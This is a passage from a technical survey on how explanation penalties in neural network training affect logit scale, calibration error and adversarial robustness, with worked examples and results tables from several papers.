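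Log-probabilities and probabilities also flatten out when the network is confident, but logits need not. This may be why *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that explaining logits located the relevant region better than explaining probabilities. Gradient methods gave markedly different results for the two. A difference between two logits avoids both problems, because g(x) cancels and the difference keeps growing after the probabilities level off.

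The offset is not random, even though training puts no pressure on it. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to rebuild photographs from a classifier's logits. They then added the same constant, between −0.3 and 0.3, to every logit. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, this mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the rebuilt photographs. When they brightened the original photographs instead, the constant needed to restore the old logits grew with the brightness. The pattern was weaker in an ordinary classifier.

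A program that compares a raw logit with a fixed threshold could accept a photograph and reject a brighter copy, even if the model gives both the same probabilities. Penalizing all the logit gradients would tend to reduce this dependence on brightness, which might help. But a threshold tuned on an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty would need to be retuned.

Developers can also control the offset directly. *Chronicals* (2026), a framework for fine-tuning language models, includes z-loss, which penalises the square of log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). This stops the logits from growing together but does not constrain the differences between them. If z-loss reached zero for every input, each logit would equal its log-probability, so their gradients would also be equal.

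### Which way each penalty pushes the scale

Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by a constant changes the scale of its logits. Ordinary training already increases this scale. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves this for any classifier that gets every training example right.

*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) shows the size of this push by comparing ways of training predictive-coding networks, a design modelled on theories of the brain. The length of the logit vector averaged 11.52 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error, about a fifteenfold difference. Yet ranking answers by confidence separated right from wrong about equally well under both losses, with scores of 0.842 and 0.836 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) describes an earlier remedy, which divides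 the logits by their length inside the loss so that enlarging them no longer lowers the loss.

An explanation penalty can work against this push or add to it, depending on which gradient it measures. The smallest useful case is a linear model with two classes. Let s be the length of its weight vector, and take a point at distance 1 from the boundary, on the correct side. The margin, the correct class's logit minus the other one, is then s, and the probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The three gradients have these sizes:

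- margin: s
- summed log-probabilities: s(2p − 1)
- loss: s(1 − p)

For a point at the same distance on the wrong side, the probability of the correct class is 1 − p, so the loss gradient is sp.

| s | p | Margin gradient | Summed log-probability gradient | Loss gradient, correct point | Loss gradient, misclassified point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 1.52 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
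| 4 | 0.98 | 4 | 3.86 | 0.07 | 3.93 |

The boundary is in the same place in every row, so the answers don't change. Penalties on the margin gradient and on the summed log-probabilities grow with s, so they favour smaller scores. The "right for the right reasons" loss uses the summed log-probabilities, so it should make a model less confident when the mask covers every feature. With a partial mask, training can also lower the penalty by moving weight from masked features to unmasked ones.

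Double backpropagation, which penalises the loss gradient, can push the other way. On the correct point, the loss gradient shrinks as s goes from 1 to 4, because the error 1 − p falls faster than s rises. For correct points, the penalty lowers the scale when confidence is below about 78%, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.28. At higher confidence it raises the scale, as cross-entropy does.

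Misclassified points push the scale down whatever its current value, and their effect is much stronger than that of correct points. Between s = 2 and s = 4, the squared gradient of the loss falls by 0.05 on the correct point and rises by 12.3 on the misclassified one, so one error outweighs nearly 240 correct points at the same distance. Double backpropagation should therefore raise the scale only when the network fits almost all its training data, as large networks often do. It should lower the scale when the labels are noisy and the network hasn't memorised them.

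These signs hold when rescaling is the only change. A real network can also lower its penalty by moving its decision boundaries or by making its output flatter around the training images, and the optimiser will combine all three.

The shrinking loss gradient also causes problems in tracing a language model's answer to the training documents behind it, which is the subject of *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). The cross-entropy gradient shrinks with 1 − p, so confidently predicted words contribute little to it. The gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), doesn't vanish in this way. In the two-class model, the log-odds equal the margin.

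*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) notes that when the logits are large enough to bring p close to one, a computer's limited precision rounds the loss gradient to exactly zero. Attacks that follow this gradient then stall, which is one form of gradient masking.

Saliency-guided training penalises the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities for the full image and for a masked copy, so the penalty depends on the scale of the scores but not on their offset. If the margin is 2 on the full image and 1 on the masked copy, the divergence is 0.067. Halving both margins lowers it to 0.026, doubling them raises it to 0.073, and quadrupling them lowers it to 0.016. The penalty is small when both predictions are close to even and also when both are close to certain. Its effect on the scale therefore depends, like that of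 double backpropagation, on how close to certain the predictions already are.

### Small attributions limit confidence

Completeness ties the size of an explanation to the size of the output. The attributions φᵢ from expected gradients add up to f(x) minus the average of f, and a sum can never exceed the total of its terms' absolute values, so

Σᵢ |φᵢ| ≥ | f(x) − average f |

Suppose f is the margin in a two-class problem and averages zero over the references. If a penalty holds the total size of the attributions to 2, the margin can't exceed 2 and the network's confidence can't exceed 88%. With a total of 1, the limit is 73%. If f is instead the probability of the correct class and averages 0.1 over the references, 90% confidence requires attributions with a total size of at least 0.8.

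Large attributions don't imply that the output is far from the average. Attributions of 5 and −5 have a total size of 10 but can belong to an output that equals the average. Plain gradients give no such limit in either direction, because they can be zero where the output has levelled off at a high value. When f is a single logit, the inequality bounds that logit but not the confidence, which can also rise when the other logits fall. For example, if the logits are 0 and −2x, every attribution for the first class is zero, but its probability approaches one as x grows.

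On average, the inequality survives the noisy single draws used in training, because noise can only add to the expected absolute size.

The inequality means something different when f is the loss. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) penalises the total size of integrated gradients of the loss, computed along the line from an image to a slightly altered copy. By completeness, that total is at least as large as the change in loss. The penalty therefore limits how much a small alteration can change the loss, and a network can keep the penalty low while being very confident about both images. One variant adds the signed sum of the attributions, which equals the rise in loss. This makes the method close to adversarial training, which trains directly on altered images.

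### Penalties that ignore scale

The penalty does not limit confidence if f is a logit or a margin and the penalty first divides the attributions by their overall size. The smoothness and sparsity priors of Erion and colleagues do this, as does any penalty that rescales a map to add up to one before comparing it with a mask. Attention supervision also does not limit the scale of the logits, because the attention weights do not depend on the last layer.

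Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, examined what goes wrong without such a division. They wanted heat maps that stay the same when an image changes slightly. The obvious penalty is the distance between the gradients of the correct logit at two nearby images. They prove that scaling the last layer by α scales this distance by α too, so a network can reduce it by shrinking its weights, with the same answers and the same gradient directions. Their alternative depends only on the angle between the two gradients u and v:

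explanation loss = ½ (1 − u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

For gradients of (3, 1) and (1, 3), the distance is 2.83 and the cosine penalty is 0.2. Dividing all the logits by ten cuts the distance to 0.283 and leaves the cosine penalty at 0.2.

The cosine is unaffected by scale but can change with offset. Suppose the network adds the same function, with a constant gradient of (10, 10), to every logit. The gradients become (13, 11) and (11, 13), which point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.007 even though every prediction is unchanged. The distance between the gradients remains 2.83. Applying the cosine to log-probabilities or to the margin would prevent this.

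Joo and colleagues combined the two penalties in their experiments because they expected the cosine penalty alone to make training unstable and let gradient sizes vary widely. They measured the stability of gradient maps as the cosine similarity between an image's maps before and after they added random noise to the image. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a standard image network.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Map stability | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Map stability |
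|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 94.0% | 0.724 | 79.0% | 0.790 |
| Distance penalty | 93.3% | 0.908 | 78.0% | 0.913 |
| Distance and cosine | 93.0% | 0.931 | 78.0% | 0.942 |

Most of the gain came from the distance penalty. Rescaling can't raise a cosine similarity, so that penalty must have done more than shrink the logits. The extra gain from the cosine term is harder to interpret. The stability score uses gradients of logits, so a shared offset could also raise it.

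### Penalising the logits themselves

Some training methods act on the logits directly, which makes the effect on scale easier to predict. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analyse linear classifiers with the loss

(1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × f(z)

Here z is the logit, signed so that positive means correct, and f is a convex function such as z². Label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% with a slightly lower one, is a special case.

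When α is above zero, the loss for each example is lowest at a finite logit, so training no longer favors ever larger weights. With f(z) = z², this optimum is about 2.8 for α = 0.01 (94% confidence) and about 1.1 for α = 0.1 (75% confidence). Training then moves the logits as close to the optimum as possible.

Beck and colleagues show that this splits the problem in two. The direction of the weights determines how tight the cluster is, and their length determines its position. For normally distributed data, they prove that the best direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical classifier, whatever the strength or form of f. Accuracy depends only on the direction, so beyond a certain point a stronger penalty mostly changes confidence. On features from a frozen ResNet-18, accuracy jumped when they added the penalty, then levelled off as α grew.

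Even a weak penalty on the logits can change which evidence a linear model weighs most, because training then optimizes for the tightest cluster instead of the widest margin.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to explanation penalties. In a linear model, a penalty on the logit gradients is weight decay, and Beck and colleagues stress that weight decay works differently because it ties all the examples together through one set of weights. A penalty on the total size of complete attributions is a closer match. By the inequality above, it is at least as large as the distance between each output and the average, which is a convex penalty on the output. But the two penalties need not have the same minimum, and nobody has extended the proof to this case.

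An older idea, logit squeezing, simply adds the overall size of a batch's logits to the loss. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, arrived at it by asking what adversarial training does to a network. They estimated the smallest change per pixel that would turn class y into class j as

(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between their gradients. Both use differences, so an offset shared by the two logits cancels. Both also scale in proportion to the logits, so shrinking the logits uniformly does not change the estimate.

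Adversarial training on MNIST shrank the gradients much more than the gaps between logits. Shafahi and colleagues asked whether squeezing the logits would also shrink the gradients. It did when they added random noise to the training images as well. With noise and a squeezing strength of 2, their MNIST network reached 97% test accuracy, and 76% under a 40-step attack. Without noise, the same strength gave only 64% test accuracy, and the network failed on every image under the attack. The robustness figures date from 2019 and call for the same caution as those for any defence that changes the scale of the logits. The failure without noise is more useful here because it shows that small logits alone don't make a network robust.

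### Scale in trained networks

A brief literature search found no measurements of logit norms for models trained with explanation penalties and matching models trained without them. The direction of the change in scale under these penalties is derived rather than measured.

Logit gradients can shrink a lot without affecting accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues penalised the full table of logit gradients in a small MNIST network. The table's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy went from 98.9% to 99.0%. Either logits thirty times smaller or logits of the original size that change more gradually across the space of images could have produced that fall.

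Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't move the boundaries between classes. In Hoffman and colleagues' plots of slices through input space, the boundaries had moved away from the examples, and the network was also more robust to random noise. It isn't known how much of the thirtyfold fall in the norm comes from smaller logits and how much from a flatter network. Weight decay alone lowered the norm to 4.6, so the answer also depends on whether the twin was trained with weight decay.

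Varga and colleagues came closest to measuring scale, tracking the sum of the squared weights as they strengthened double backpropagation. Without weight decay, a stronger penalty gave smaller weights, but with weight decay it gave larger ones until accuracy collapsed at λ of about 20 and the weights shrank again. Weights are an imperfect guide to logits, since one layer can grow while another shrinks. But the two-class calculation omits weight decay, so it could not have predicted that this routine training setting would reverse the effect on the weights.

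## Calibration: whether confidence still matches accuracy

In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. An explanation penalty that changes the scale of the logits can disturb this match without changing any answers.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, for example from 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

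ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

The ECE can depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. Suppose half of a model's predictions have a confidence of 0.799 and are always right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.801 and are right 60% of the time. If both halves share a bin, its accuracy and average confidence are both 0.8 and the ECE is zero. If a bin boundary at 0.8 separates them, the ECE is 0.20.

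Because of such instabilities, *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) uses a measure without bins. Smooth calibration error multiplies each prediction's error by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the confidence, then takes the largest average these weights can give. The weight can't change faster than the confidence does, so the two halves in the example must get almost the same weight. Their errors then nearly cancel, and the result is about 0.0002.

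Neither measure shows whether a model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction 80% confidence gets a perfect score of zero, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Refitting the temperature

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for poor calibration. Developers divide all the logits by one number T, the temperature, which they choose to minimise cross-entropy on labelled data held out from training. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and changing T doesn't change its answers.

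Suppose a two-class model is right on 90% of images, and its two logits differ by 3 on every image. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 95.3%. If a penalty halves the logits, the difference falls to 1.5 and the confidence to 81.8%.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Best T | ECE after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated twin | 90% | 95.3% | 0.053 | 1.37 | 0 |
| Logits halved | 90% | 81.8% | 0.082 | 0.68 | 0 |

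Overconfidence of 5 points has become underconfidence of 8 points, although no answers changed. If the developers keep the twin's temperature of 1.37 for the penalised model, its confidence drops further, to 75%.

Developers can check whether the penalty only rescaled the model's confidence by refitting the temperature T for both models, since a single temperature undoes any uniform change of scale. If the penalised model's ECE still differs from its twin's, the penalty has changed the ordering or the shape of its confidence.

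For example, suppose the penalised model and its twin give the same answers, and are right on 98% of the easy half of the images and 73% of the hard half. The twin's logits differ by 4 on easy images and 1 on hard ones, which gives confidences of 98.2% and 73.1%, almost the same as its accuracy. The penalised model's logits differ by 3 and 2, so its confidences are 95.3% and 88.1%, and its ECE is 0.089. The best temperature, 1.27, lowers this only to 0.082, because dividing both differences by the same number can't restore their ratio.

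The diagnostic can miss a change in how informative the model's confidence is. If the penalised model's two logits differed by 2 on every image, refitting the temperature would bring its ECE to zero, even though its confidence would no longer distinguish easy images from hard ones. Developers therefore also need to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The best temperature can also change when the scale of the logits doesn't. If accuracy fell from 90% to 82% with the logits unchanged, the best T would rise from 1.37 to 1.98.

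Label smoothing leaves calibration error that refitting the temperature can't fix. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) compares versions of BERT on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Refitting the temperature lowered the ordinary model's ECE from 2.54% to 1.14%. With label smoothing, it raised the ECE from 7.12% to 8.37%, which is possible because the temperature is chosen to minimise cross-entropy, not ECE.

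### Sharpness, margins and the input gradient

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration while training a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. They repeatedly measured its ECE and its sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change in the direction of greatest curvature. On the training data, ECE and sharpness rose, peaked and fell together, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.92 across five optimisers.

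On test data, the correlation was higher for three of the optimisers, at 0.96 to 0.98. It weakened to 0.15 for AdamW, a widely used optimiser, and reversed to −0.10 for Muon, a newer one that evens out the size of updates across directions. The correlation for Muon varied so much between learning rates (a standard deviation of 0.28) that it is compatible with no link. Muon brought the training ECE close to zero, but the network was still overconfident on test images.

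Morosini and colleagues explain the link through the margin m, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. For K classes, they prove that

ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of e⁻ᵐ

The same average also bounds the sharpness when multiplied by a constant that depends on how strongly the logits respond to the weights. If the network gets every training image right, the ECE must also be at least 1/K times the average. With two classes and a margin of 3 on every image, the ECE is 0.047, between its lower limit of 0.025 and its upper limit of 0.050.

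The upper bound is much less useful when the network misclassifies some images, because a wrong answer has a negative margin. In the halved-logit example, suppose the twin has a margin of 3 on 90% of images and −3 on the rest. The bound is 2.05, although an ECE can't exceed 1. Halving the logits lowers the bound to 0.65 but raises the ECE from 0.053 to 0.082. The bound therefore can't predict whether an explanation penalty will help or harm calibration on test data.

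Sharpness also differs from the input gradient, the quantity that explanation penalties act on, because it describes the effect of changing the weights rather than the pixels. The earlier one-pixel network, z = v × max(0, wx + b), has a logit of 3 and an input gradient of 6 when x = 1, w = 2, b = −1 and v = 3. Dividing w and b by ten and multiplying v by ten changes neither number, nor the output for any other input. Yet with a two-class cross-entropy loss, the measure of sharpness that Morosini and colleagues use rises about 95-fold.

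Results on sharpness are therefore only indirect evidence about explanation penalties. The most detailed are in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the original weights using the gradient at that point. Tan and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the loss's curvature, that this acts like ordinary training with an added reward for less certain predictions. They also report ECE before and after refitting the temperature for three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

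| Network | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.97% | 3.39% | 1.80% |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.32% | 1.52% | 1.54% |
| ViT-S/32 | Ordinary | 65.03% | 9.11% | 2.63% |
| ViT-S/32 | SAM | 69.21% | 3.04% | 1.18% |
| ViT-S/16 | Ordinary | 71.35% | 9.72% | 3.66% |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.42% | 1.76% | 1.66% |

Refitting removed between 75% and 86% of the difference between the two kinds of training, so a single temperature could have produced most of SAM's advantage. The remainder suggests some change in the shape of confidence, though accuracy also rose by about four points in the two image transformers (ViTs).

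Flatness may not explain the advantage. In the small network of Morosini and colleagues, SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary training did but improved calibration on the training data only slightly.

### Direct measurements

A brief literature search found three direct measurements of calibration under penalties on input gradients or attributions. The penalties in all three were meant to improve calibration or generalization, not explanations. The search found no measurements of expected calibration error (ECE) for models whose attention was supervised with human rationales.

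The cleanest comparison is from Morosini and colleagues, who trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without a penalty on the squared input gradient of the margin. They kept the other training choices fixed.

| Optimiser | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | ECE without penalty | ECE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.8% | 0.081 | 0.053 |
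| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.3% | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.0% | 0.065 | 0.046 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 84.1% | 0.020 | 0.016 |

ECE (expected calibration error) fell with every optimiser, though not necessarily because the penalty made the networks less confident. If the networks were overconfident in every confidence bin, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. By that estimate, the penalty raised average confidence from 83.3% to 86.1% with SGD (stochastic gradient descent), and calibration improved only because accuracy rose more. With SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), estimated confidence fell from 87.0% to 85.7%, but the change in ECE was smaller than the variation between runs.

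The two-class calculation for the margin gradient predicted smaller logits, and so lower confidence. The mixed estimates don't settle whether that prediction is right, because a network that generalises better can have larger margins on test images even if its logits have shrunk elsewhere. Refitted temperatures would help separate the two effects, but Morosini and colleagues do not report them.

In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder (2024) apply a gradient penalty at every layer of a language model. Words are discrete, so the method differentiates with respect to embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. It penalises both the size of the derivatives and how quickly they change. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, they report better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of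 language-understanding tasks. One version of the method also applies the penalty to additional unlabelled text, so it differs from ordinary fine-tuning in its data as well as in the penalty.

The attribution penalty of Li and colleagues is based on the idea that a model's attributions should not indicate strong evidence for a wrong answer. They score each word by multiplying its attention weight by the gradient for that weight, then multiply the overall size of these scores by the model's confidence. The penalty applies whenever this product is larger for a misclassified example than for a correctly classified one in the same training batch.

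The table shows three of their twelve comparisons, with ECE in percent. SNLI is the sentence test described above, QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and HellaSWAG asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT. The models tested on SNLI and QQP were also trained on those datasets, but the models tested on HellaSWAG were trained on a different one.

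| Model and test data | Ordinary | With penalty | Ordinary, refitted | With penalty, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 2.54 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| BERT, HellaSWAG | 12.62 | 11.64 | 12.83 | 2.11 |

On SNLI, part of the calibration gain remained after the temperature was refitted. On QQP, the penalised RoBERTa looked better calibrated before refitting but was slightly worse once both models had their best temperature. On HellaSWAG, almost all of the difference appeared only after refitting. Test accuracy barely changed in any of these cases.

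However, the experiment doesn't show that smaller attributions improve calibration. Confidence is a factor in the penalty, so training can lower the penalty just by making the model less confident when it is wrong. Li and colleagues also took their baseline accuracies from an earlier paper, so the ordinary models may not match the penalized ones in every other respect.

The closest evidence on attention supervision is indirect. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used the eye movements of eight radiologists and trainees to black out the unviewed parts of chest X-rays. They trained image classifiers on these altered X-rays, then froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer on the originals. This guides the model towards regions that experts looked at, but doesn't use an explanation penalty.

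For distinguishing normal from abnormal X-rays, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.142 without gaze data to 0.116 with one reader's gaze and to between 0.069 and 0.080 with groups of readers. For classifying severity into four grades, it fell only from 0.301 to between 0.275 and 0.294. More readers also meant more training images, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of adding readers came from their gaze and how much from the extra data.

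Kittisut and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. For the normal-or-abnormal question, it improved from 0.103 to between 0.085 and 0.087. Always predicting the overall share of abnormal X-rays would score 0.087, with an ECE of zero. The models became better at ranking X-rays, but their probabilities were barely more accurate overall than that constant guess.

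### Penalties that are too strong

A penalty that corrects overconfidence can cause underconfidence if it is too strong. In a linear model, penalising the logit gradient is the same as weight decay, so results on weight decay apply to it. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) shows that logistic regression goes from overconfident to underconfident as weight decay increases. Choosing the strength that minimises the loss gave better calibration than the one that minimises the error rate, with little difference in accuracy. Fujisawa and Futami find a similar trade-off for kernel methods, a more flexible class of models. Their guarantee weakens when the penalty is very strong or so weak that the model can fit noise.

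A hard limit on the gradient also limits confidence. Suppose a two-class model's margin can change by at most 1.5 per unit of distance, and an image lies one unit from the decision boundary. Its margin can't exceed 1.5, so the model's confidence can't exceed 81.8%, even if it is right on every such image. *LiST* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions about training, the best temperature is exactly 1 at some limit. A tighter limit can force underconfidence. Explanation penalties usually set no hard limit, but a large λ can have much the same effect.

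### Fine-tuning on written rationales

Language models can also learn from written explanations. Here, a rationale is a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer, not a set of marked words in the input. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with rationales and answers. Each task had 20,000 training examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer.

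The confidence for each question is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. If seven of the ten match, the confidence is 70%. Because this is a vote share rather than a softmax probability, the results don't show how the logits changed.

Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, while calibration was better on 12 than after training on answers alone, so on at least five tasks the model became less accurate but better calibrated. Accuracy rose most in arithmetic, by more than 40 points on each of the four tasks. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average ECE was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 with rationales. Before any fine-tuning, it was 0.122, or 0.105 when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

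Across tasks, ECE improved by about 0.75 points more for each additional point of accuracy gained, with a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty, since rationales helped most on hard tasks. Part of the link is arithmetic. If all ten sampled answers always agree, confidence is 100% and ECE equals the error rate, so each extra point of accuracy lowers ECE by one point. However, their fitted line also predicts that ECE would improve by about 4.6 points with no change in accuracy, so higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement.

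They suggest that a model trained on answers alone can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of a single word or number, whereas a rationale spreads the loss over a long text. They did not test this directly. To test whether the extra length lowered accuracy, they replaced the rationales with meaningless placeholders of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the drop in accuracy came from the content of the rationales.

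## Resistance to small deliberate changes of the input

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make the model get it wrong. Explanation penalties that shrink the input gradient should make such attacks harder.

### Step size times gradient norm

Close to an input x, the loss behaves almost like a straight line. For a small change v,

ℓ(x + v) ≈ ℓ(x) + v · ∇ₓℓ

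Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging choice moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which raises it by about

ε × ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁

Here ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. If the limit applies to the overall length of the change instead, the ordinary length of the gradient, ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂, replaces ‖∇ₓℓ‖₁.

The small effects of changing individual pixels add up. Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the derivative of the loss is 0.02 for each pixel. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss then adds about 0.1 × 784 × 0.02 = 1.57 to it. If the network gave the right digit a probability of 90%, that probability falls to about 19%. With gradients half as large, it falls only to 41%.

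The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that takes this one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps within the same limit and recalculates the gradient after each one. Researchers usually give the limit on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 levels. They report accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the model still gets right.

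### Where the straight line fails

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, work out what else a network needs besides small gradients. Let m(x) be the margin of a correctly classified image, and let ω(ε) be the largest error that the straight-line estimate can make for changes of size up to ε. No change of that size can alter the answer if

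m(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε × ‖∇m(x)‖

With a margin of 2, a gradient norm of 1 and a step of 1, a straight-line approximation puts the worst-case margin at 1. If ω is 0.5, the margin stays at 0.5 or above and the answer cannot change. If ω is 1.5, the margin could fall to −0.5 and the answer could change, even though the gradient at the image is the same.

A gradient penalty acts directly on only one of these three quantities. Dividing all the logits by ten divides all three by ten, which lowers the penalty without making the network harder to fool. A ReLU network can also be nearly flat at an image but rise steeply as soon as the next unit switches on. The error ω captures this, but Finlay and Oberman can only estimate it for a real network by sampling, so in practice their inequality is a rough guide and not a guarantee.

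### Gradient masking

Curvature can also mislead the attacker through gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead attacks to damaging inputs that still exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared many defences on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the networks, with attacks limited to 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard suite that combines several gradient attacks with one that only queries the model's outputs.

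| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On FGSM examples, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Curvature penalty | 77.5 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The network trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than untouched ones, but the PGD attack succeeded every time. Gomes plotted the loss of such networks along the gradient and found that it rose sharply close to the image and then dropped. The gradient pointed toward this small peak, and FGSM's single large step overshot it.

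Four signs suggest masking:

- attacks that use only the model's outputs succeed more often than attacks that use its gradients;
- an attack with no size limit still fails on some images, although it could turn every image plain grey;
- larger changes don't lower accuracy;
- one-step attacks do far worse than attacks with many steps.

Gomes also proposes measurements that need less computation, such as the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to the same image. It was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD examples and 0.07 for the one trained on FGSM examples. But it was also low, at 0.06, for the ordinary network, which had no defence, so a low value is a warning of masking only when a model also appears robust.

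### Gradient penalties as a defence, 2017 to 2022

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suspected that noisy explanations and vulnerability to attack had the same cause. They trained small image networks with double backpropagation on three datasets of digit and letter images, and tested them mainly with one-step attacks. They also tried penalising the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, which is used in the "right for the right reasons" loss, but double backpropagation gave the best robustness.

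The penalised networks resisted images altered to fool other networks well. They seemed vulnerable to images made with their own gradients, and those images fooled all the other networks equally well. Many of the altered digits looked like the attacker's target digit, and people in a small study rated these mistakes as more legitimate. If a changed 0 looks like a 6, answering "6" is hardly a failure, so accuracy against the original label understates how sensibly such a network behaves.

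The same experiments included a clear case of masking. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one, made the gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero. FGSM therefore left the images unchanged, and the network seemed safe. Ross and Doshi-Velez then fooled it with images altered using another network's gradients.

Two years later, Finlay and Oberman reported that gradient penalties were competitive with adversarial training and did not cause gradient masking. Masking was a concern because earlier defences based on small gradients had failed that way. The researchers attacked 1,000 images per dataset with four methods: PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a boundary attack that needs no gradients, and a method that searches further from the original image. For each image, they kept the smallest change that fooled the model. PGD usually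 found it, but one of the others found it for a significant share of images, so PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

Their CIFAR-10 results, converted from error rates to accuracy, are as follows.

| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
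| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

The penalty clearly made the network harder to fool. However, adversarial training with the smaller limit was more accurate in every column, so the penalty's main advantage was speed. On ImageNet, the penalty helped only against very small changes. It lowered the top-five error, the share of images whose correct class was not among the network's top five answers, from 90% to 53% at 2/255, but the error was still 96% at 8/255.

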